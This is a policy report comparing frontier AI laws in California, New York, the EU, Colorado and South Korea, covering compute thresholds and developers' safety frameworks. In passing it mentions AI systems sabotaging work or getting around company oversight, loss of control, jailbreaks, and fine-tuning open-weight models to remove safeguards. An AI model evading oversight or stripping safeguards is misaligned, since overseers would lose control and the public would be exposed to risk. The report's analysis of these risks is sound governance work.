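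Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

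The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with or automation of sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale

SB 53 does not mention manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

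A signatory writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model and compares the results with that limit. If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. The company also sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the release acceptable. Independent evaluators have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

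The EU goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines. SB 53 gives California officials no comparable power to test a model or take it off the market.

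The difference is smaller in practice than these powers suggest, because a company that signs the code still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a weak criterion, but neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit. The public also sees less in Europe than in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions. Under the code, signatories send the full documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European system therefore depends more than California's on the regulator's skill and willingness to act, and less on journalists, researchers and competitors reading what companies publish.

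### The laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | EU rules for models with systemic risk | EU rules for high-risk uses | Colorado SB 26-189 | South Korea's framework act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Enacted; apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | In force, with a grace period for fines |
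| What it regulates | Development and release of models above 10^26 operations | General-purpose models on the EU market, usually above 10^25 operations | Systems for use in listed fields | Tools that influence important decisions about people | High-impact uses, generative AI, and systems at or above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the duties | Developer | Developer | Mainly the provider; also the deployer | Developer and deployer | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it |
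| Which harms | Catastrophic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Wrong or unexplained decisions about individuals | Harm to life, safety and basic rights |
| When the duties apply | Before and at release, and during internal use | Throughout the model's life | Before sale and during use | Before the decision and after an adverse one | Before and during the service |
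| What it demands | Disclosure and incident reports | Testing, mitigation, and reports to the regulator | Standards for data, oversight and accuracy | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Risk management, explanation, supervision and labels |
| Who is protected, and the remedy | The public, through civil penalties; whistleblowers can sue | The public, through fines and restrictions on the model | Affected people, who can complain and ask for an explanation | Affected people, who can seek correction and review; the attorney general enforces | Users and affected people, through government orders and small fines |

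### One model that screens applicants and can hack

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A retailer uses the model to rank job applicants in Sacramento, Denver, Munich and Seoul. The model can also help someone break into a computer network.

Under SB 53, the developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic cyber risk and publish a summary of its assessment of this model. The act covers only part of the hacking problem, because its cyberattack clause doesn't cover a model helping a human hacker. It does nothing for a rejected applicant in Sacramento and places no duties on the retailer, although National Law Review notes that frontier laws may affect how business customers check their suppliers and what assurances they obtain in contracts.

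That applicant may have rights under California's privacy regulations instead. Under these regulations, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), larger businesses will have to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions. They must usually also offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human, although some hiring tools qualify for an exception. Zweifel-Keegan gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) gives the compliance date as 1 April. The regulations apply only when the technology replaces human judgment. They probably do not apply if a trained manager in Sacramento reviews the ranking alongside other information and has the power to reject it.

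A manager's review does not exempt the Denver retailer's tool from the law. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that an interim draft of the state's rules, from October, went further. Under that draft, a ranking is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the ranking and the decision matches it. The retailer must therefore notify applicants, explain rejections and arrange human review where that is commercially reasonable.

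Under Colorado's law, the developer must give the retailer the required documentation if it marketed the model for hiring or agreed to that use in the contract. If the retailer instead pasted résumés into a general chatbot whose terms forbid this, the developer would probably have no duties. The retailer probably still would, because the statute exempts general chatbots only when nobody intends to use them for a consequential decision. The law does not require either company to do anything about the model's hacking ability.

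In Munich, the developer already has to assess and reduce the hacking risk, including the risk that the model helps a human attacker, if the model is new enough for the 2025 rules to apply. The applicant has to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law until the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027. From then, the company that supplies the hiring system must meet the standards for data, accuracy and human oversight, unless the grace clause applies. If the retailer itself turns a general assistant into a hiring system, it may become the provider and take on those duties.

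In Seoul, the company offering the hiring tool must manage its risks and provide for human supervision. The act places its duties on the companies that supply AI, and the retailer probably counts as a user if it only uses the tool for its own recruitment. The frontier provision covers the model's wider safety risks.

If the ranking favored younger applicants, Colorado's notices might help an older applicant in Denver discover the problem and bring a discrimination claim. If a criminal used the same model to shut down a hospital's computers, the notices would not help the hospital. SB 53 would not directly help either the applicant or the hospital, because age discrimination is not a listed harm and a human directed the attack. The European Commission could require the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards against hacking, but the AI Act would not give the hospital a right to damages.

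### What each approach does better

The hacking case shows why it makes sense to put some duties on developers. A law like Colorado's depends on deployers being identifiable businesses with an interest in complying. A person planning a cyberattack will not post the required notices or keep records for the attorney general. But a regulator can find the developer, and the developer can test for the danger in advance. SB 53 can apply before a model is released, even while only the developer's staff are using it, whereas a law on consequential decisions has nothing to regulate at that stage.

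The hiring case supports regulating uses instead. The retailer knows which applicants it attracts and whether its managers follow the ranking, while the developer of a general model does not. The retailer can also change the decision. A law on uses also covers a small model that produces unfair results, which no compute threshold would catch. And it gives the affected person something specific to ask for, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves the public to read reports.

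But regulating how AI is used burdens many more organizations. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law has no revenue threshold and applies to nonprofits. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warns that the law's notice and review duties may materially reduce the efficiency employers hope to gain from screening software. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, which already have safety staff and lawyers.

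The two approaches seem to be complements, since each places duties on the party best able to prevent the harm it targets. The EU, South Korea and Connecticut have adopted both. Connecticut's SB 5 combines provisions on frontier models with rules for automated employment decisions and AI companions, according to National Law Review. California has used separate statutes. In the same session as SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, as Latham & Watkins reports. SB 243 addresses chatbot-related suicides, which SB 53's definition leaves out.

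The argument against the narrow approach is that it may make broader laws less likely to pass, if legislators and voters feel that a frontier law has dealt with AI. Large developers may also find it useful to support a law that requires documents they already publish, because it makes a more demanding law look less urgent. Some recent events fit this account. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to give written notice when using automated tools for employment decisions, in the weeks after he signed SB 53. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, while its powers over the largest models began in August 2026, and Colorado has abandoned its duty of care.

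It is hard to show that the frontier laws caused any of this. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that autumn, and California's privacy regulations will require some employers to give notice anyway. The EU adopted both sets of rules in the same act, and a major reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Colorado's lawmakers had been trying to revise their law since the governor signed it in 2024. SB 53 did not exist in its final form until more than a year after that signing. The Justice Department also moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado act shortly before the legislature replaced it. Broad laws affect more businesses and so attract more opposition, which explains their difficulties at least as well as crowding out does.

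The argument that frontier AI laws crowd out other AI regulation is stronger for federal legislation. A California law on frontier models leaves Colorado free to regulate AI in hiring, but Congress could pass narrow rules for frontier developers and, in the same statute, override state laws on hiring or chatbots. The people those state laws protect would then lose that protection, even if the frontier rules were good.

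## Which models and developers are covered

Frontier laws apply to very few companies, partly because they define harm narrowly and partly because most duties apply only to developers that meet two thresholds. The first is training compute, a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. The second is company size, measured by revenue, spending or both. A company that meets the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. If it also meets the size threshold, it is a large frontier developer and has many more.

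Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, though such a test would be a better criterion. A developer does know roughly how much computation it plans to use. Bommasani and colleagues describe useful thresholds as compromises between the property that deserves scrutiny and something a regulator can measure. They also point out that a threshold divides models into two groups, although most risks vary continuously. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they burden so few companies. It says only a handful can train a frontier model, and only once or twice a year. The usual American threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, had already appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

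### The thresholds compared

New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to adopt California's two tests almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute figure but has three tiers and measures size differently.

| Text and tier | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute | Company size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
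| Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | Proposal | No figure | Examples only: revenue of about $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Proposal | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Anthropic |
| SB 53, frontier developer | In force | More than 10^26 | No test | AGORA |
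| SB 53, large frontier developer | In force | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | AGORA |
| RAISE Act as amended, both tiers | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | New York State Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Introduced, not passed | More than 10^26 | No test | House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Introduced, not passed | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | House of Representatives |
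| FRONTIER Act, very large | Introduced, not passed | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | House of Representatives |

(The July text of the FRONTIER Act misprints the compute threshold as 10 times 26, which is 260 operations. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure of 10^26.)

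All three statutory texts include affiliates' revenue, so a corporation cannot avoid the higher tier by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. They also count revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer under SB 53 even if it earned nothing from AI. Anthropic's 2026 proposal counts only AI revenue, so it would not cover the chain unless the chain spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

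According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead. Unlike SB 53, it exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and accredited New York universities when they do academic research. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit.

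### Which duties apply to whom

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | All | All |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | All, but only in the transparency report |
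| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large and very large |
| Publish the results of risk assessments for each new model | Large | Large | All, for assessments made under a safety framework |
| Send the government summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large and very large |
| Register with the government | None | Large | Large and very large |
| Pay for an outside audit of compliance | None | None | Large and very large |
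| Retain an independent verification organization | None | None | Very large |

A smaller frontier developer has to tell the public that its model exists, what it is for and how to contact the company. It does not have to publish anything about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to be stricter for these developers. It requires risk assessments in transparency reports whatever the developer's size, but only assessments made under a safety framework, which smaller developers don't need to have.

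Even the basic duties may be hard to enforce against smaller companies. New York's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, and so does California's, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's penalties, by contrast, would apply to every frontier developer.

### Calculating training compute

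The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, processing takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so their estimates count only the parameters used.

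Suppose a model has 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters and its developer trains it on 4 × 10^13 (40 trillion) tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The model is 4 percent below the threshold, so it is not yet a frontier model in California. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. If this takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. All three texts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

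The company may have become a frontier developer earlier than that, because SB 53 covers a person who has begun to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was probably a frontier developer from the first day of training; otherwise, it became one later.

A result this close to the threshold depends on how the company counts computation. SB 53 does not prescribe a method or specify whether to include computation used to generate artificial training data. Outsiders can make their own estimate only if they know the number of parameters and tokens, which a developer may keep secret. The legislature seems to have anticipated the problem, because it requires California's Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions, to consider whether people other than the developer can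 verify that a model is covered and whether a company can tell before training begins that its model will be covered.

### A laboratory with little revenue

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over three years it has earned $60 million and spent $3 billion on developing AI.

A frontier developer that has earned $60 million and spent more than $1 billion over 36 months would not be a large frontier developer under SB 53, because its revenue would be far below the $500 million threshold even if it had earned it all in one year. It would have to publish basic facts about its model, but not a safety framework or risk assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large frontier developer, because it has earned more than $50 million and spent more than $1 billion over 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.

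It is less certain whether Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover the laboratory, because its spending averages exactly $1 billion a year and the proposal requires more than that. The laboratory would never be covered if it spent the same amount every year, but it would be covered in the third year if it spent $500 million, then $1 billion, then $1.5 billion.

The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test. If the same laboratory had earned $40 million instead of $60 million, it would fall into the lowest tier even if it had spent $20 billion. This could well happen, because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells much. Spending seems a better test than revenue for these laws, because it is more closely related to what a company's models can do, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI can afford to write a safety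 framework. Anthropic's proposal, under which either test is enough, handles this case better than SB 53 or the federal bill.

### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years from now:

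10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A developer could then build a model just as dangerous as today's frontier models and have no duties under SB 53. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 a year, the same capability would need only about 2.8 × 10^22 operations after two years. The range of estimates is too wide for anyone to set a schedule for lowering the threshold with much confidence. The estimates also describe capabilities in general, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill might fall more slowly or more quickly.

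Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. *The Closing Window* notes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Any threshold low enough to cover the dangerous models would then also cover a huge number of harmless ones.

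A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computation becomes cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and some of them will train models well behind the frontier. The law would then require reports on those models but not on more dangerous ones trained with fewer operations.

### Who can change the thresholds

California and New York both leave changes in coverage to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department may recommend replacing compute and revenue with other criteria, such as what a model can do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but Wiener dropped that power to address opposition.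 In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to recommend amendments in a yearly report, starting in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds without a new law, but not lower them. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and decide "whether an increase is warranted". The under secretary would have to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency and set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

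These instructions conflict with the limit on the official's power. Better algorithms can make models trained with less compute dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official may not lower it. If the government learned in 2028 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, only Congress could extend the law to it. The limit does protect small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, and the official could still respond if cheaper computation brought too many models under the law.

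Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Its 2025 outline also called for periodic review.

### Models that the thresholds miss

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised much the same objection to SB 53 that Newsom had made to SB 1047. In a joint letter that the California committee reproduced, they argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also quoted the California Report, which cautions against generic company-level thresholds because they can miss small developers and cover large companies that are only experimenting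 with AI.

The bill already had two tiers when the groups wrote, and its basic duties applied to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. But those duties don't include assessing catastrophic risk, so the groups' criticism was valid for developers below the revenue line. The developer of a model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act, a gap that the legislature left for later legislation. Both gaps came partly from changes that the committee says were made to address opponents' concerns: excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million.

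The researcher Sara Hooker goes further and rejects fixed compute thresholds altogether. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are likely to fail. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways around a threshold, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one and gets similar capabilities with much less computation. New York's original act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The amended act dropped that rule, the only provision in any of these laws aimed directly at this workaround.

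Another way around a threshold is to use more computation when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds ignore this computation, known as inference. The omission matters more for models below the threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that becomes dangerous only when someone runs it with a great deal of computation. If a model is above the threshold, a large developer already has to assess its risks however people use it.

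Modified models are harder to deal with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Another company could then fine-tune it to remove its safeguards with fewer than 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computation the developer itself has used or intends to use, so it probably doesn't cover the second company. This is open to argument, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them.

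The three business groups wanted SB 53 to make clear that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such exemption. Leaving it out seems right for open-weight models, because the original developer can foresee that people will modify them and is the last company with a clear duty to assess the risk. An exemption would be easier to justify if the law also covered the companies that modify the models.

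*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening of models but cannot govern what happens after training. This is a reasonable defense of SB 53, which uses a compute threshold to decide who must file reports, though it would be a weaker defense of a law that treated every model below the threshold as safe.

### Whether the thresholds favor large laboratories

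Some critics accuse large laboratories of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue such a strategy and said it was harming start-ups. The critics worry that a company with hundreds of safety staff and lawyers can easily handle reporting duties that would slow down a new competitor.

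Anthropic replies that it has asked for small companies to be exempt. In its July 2025 post, it said that the thresholds should avoid burdening start-ups and invited them to comment on where to set the figures. In its letter supporting SB 53, it also said that the law would create a level playing field, because laboratories might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. That is a commercial motive, since Anthropic already pays for this work and wants its rivals to do the same. But those rivals are mostly companies at least as large as Anthropic, such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

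By 2026, Anthropic was asking states for stricter rules. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The reporter was less sure, noting that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital and that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably qualify. That doubt is justified for Anthropic's June proposal, which would cover a company with no revenue if it trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a start-up with that budget is hardly small, and a safety framework would cost it a tiny share of what it spends.

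The thresholds in SB 53 are therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture. A law designed to burden start-ups would not exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and trade groups that represent large technology companies sought to change the bill. The law's requirements are better grounds for suspecting capture, because large laboratories must provide documents that most of them already published. Lowering the thresholds would not make those requirements more demanding, and it would bring more small companies under the law.

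## The safety framework a developer must publish

A large frontier developer's safety framework sets the method for its other disclosures under SB 53, because at each release the developer summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, counted twelve companies that had voluntarily published such a framework, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Twenty companies had agreed to do so under the Seoul commitments. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover and requires large developers to follow the framework they publish.

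### What it must cover

In AGORA's copy of the act, the developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

- taking account of national and international standards, and of best practices on which the industry agrees
- setting thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying mitigations, based on the test results
- reviewing the results and the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
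- using third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, whether by outsiders or by its own staff
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these procedures
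- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

A developer would break the law if its framework omitted one of these topics. But it could cover third-party assessment by writing that it consults outside experts only when its own staff are unsure.

New York's list is the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, so one document should serve for both. The House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act lists nine similar topics but has no item on applying mitigations. This looks like a drafting mistake, because another item requires developers to review "such mitigation".

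### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company that ignored a voluntary policy mainly risked its reputation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the commitments in the framework are now legally binding, and a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

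OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, says that OpenAI protects unreleased model weights with encryption and access controls, such as approval by several people. If OpenAI stored those weights unencrypted, California could seek a penalty even if nobody stole them. But the framework also says that OpenAI tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate", and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove a breach of that commitment.

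A binding framework therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's experience with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can break a precise promise. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

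No regulator could have fined Anthropic for those lapses in 2024. Under SB 53, a similar lapse could count as a violation if the company had made the same promises in its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against promising a three-month interval, even if the company intended to keep it.

### One risk in two companies' policies

Anthropic published its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its summary, Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The framework describes a tiered system for evaluating what a model can do in these areas, along with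 the company's mitigations, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents.

Anthropic says that much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, including those in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's treatment of biological weapons shows how a threshold leads to a test and then to a safeguard. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to develop such weapons. Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when its tests could not rule out the need for them.

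Anthropic had outlined its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. To prevent misuse, it planned four layers:

- controls on who could use a version of the model with adjusted safeguards
- classifiers, which are machine-learning models that screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time
- slower, more detailed monitoring of conversations for threats
- a procedure for finding and fixing new "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around the safeguards

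To prevent theft of the weights, it planned to require approval from more than one person and a hardware security device for access.

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for biological and chemical risk. A tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. A tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human once connected to the right equipment.

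Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs evaluations that approximate the danger, and it decides in advance which scores suggest the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". Like Anthropic, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

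If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further mitigations reduce the risk to that level. Because OpenAI has designated this document as its California framework, it would arguably break the law by releasing a model it had judged too dangerous, even though SB 53 itself sets no such limit. The state would struggle to show a breach in a less obvious case, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also doesn't specify, in its chapter on mitigations, which safeguards a tier 2 biological model must have.

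The two companies set similar main thresholds, based on whether a model helps someone with basic technical training. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. This is sensible because a company that compared each model with its rivals' latest chatbots might find only a small increase in danger each time, even if the total increase had become large.

OpenAI's framework also shows how much freedom a company has in covering the harms on California's list. Its safeguards are mainly against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it will continue to research nuclear and radiological risks. Its working definition of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths but not the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts, although OpenAI refers to the act's definition elsewhere.

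Both companies describe these thresholds in words. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, illustrates a numerical one. It has a cyber tier that begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must secure its weights well enough to keep out most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

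An outside tester with access to the model could check whether it had reached that tier, whereas a threshold like "meaningful assistance" is much harder to check. But METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient, so a company could keep a precise promise and still leave a serious risk in place.

### Changing the framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York has the same rule. Neither state requires an official to approve the change, and SB 53 does not specify what counts as a good justification.

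Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that reaches its biological threshold until outside experts have tested the safeguards. Its new model reaches the threshold, the tests would take two months, and a rival is about to release a similar model. Releasing the model anyway would break the law, but the company can apparently delete the promise from its framework and release the model the same day. It then has 30 days to publish the change and explain it, and the explanation could be that a competitor was about to get ahead. California might argue that the old version remains binding until the company publishes the new one, but the act contains no such rule.

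Anthropic has already made a large change of this kind to its voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. The company now publishes a "roadmap" of detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

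The research organization GovAI defended the decision with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concluding that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. GovAI added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other companies reacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's argument is a good reason to correct a promise the company no longer expects to keep, but it does little for people who had already acted on that promise.

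SB 53 would not have prevented this change even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, because Anthropic published the new version along with its reasons, which is all the act requires. The act would have prevented Anthropic from leaving the old promise on its website while secretly ignoring it. When Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, two months before it publicly abandoned this promise, it said that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly".

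Smaller changes can matter too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded insiders working for a highly sophisticated state, and the new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month it first applied ASL-3. A company making such a change to its legally required framework today would be the first to decide whether the change was material and so needed a published justification. The FRONTIER Act would give developers less discretion. It defines a material modification as a significant change, including one in how the company assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, and requires an official to set more detailed criteria.

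Anthropic says that it uses a separate compliance framework to meet SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. Changing the policy therefore does not by itself change the company's obligations under the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

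OpenAI also has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in a post of 28 May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to the legal requirements.

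This arrangement lets a company keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document the state can enforce. A court might not accept the separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. But the duty to comply most naturally refers to the framework the developer publishes under the act, and both companies have said which document that is.

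### Whether companies should write their own standard

Critics of SB 53 object that it lets companies decide what they will be held to. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

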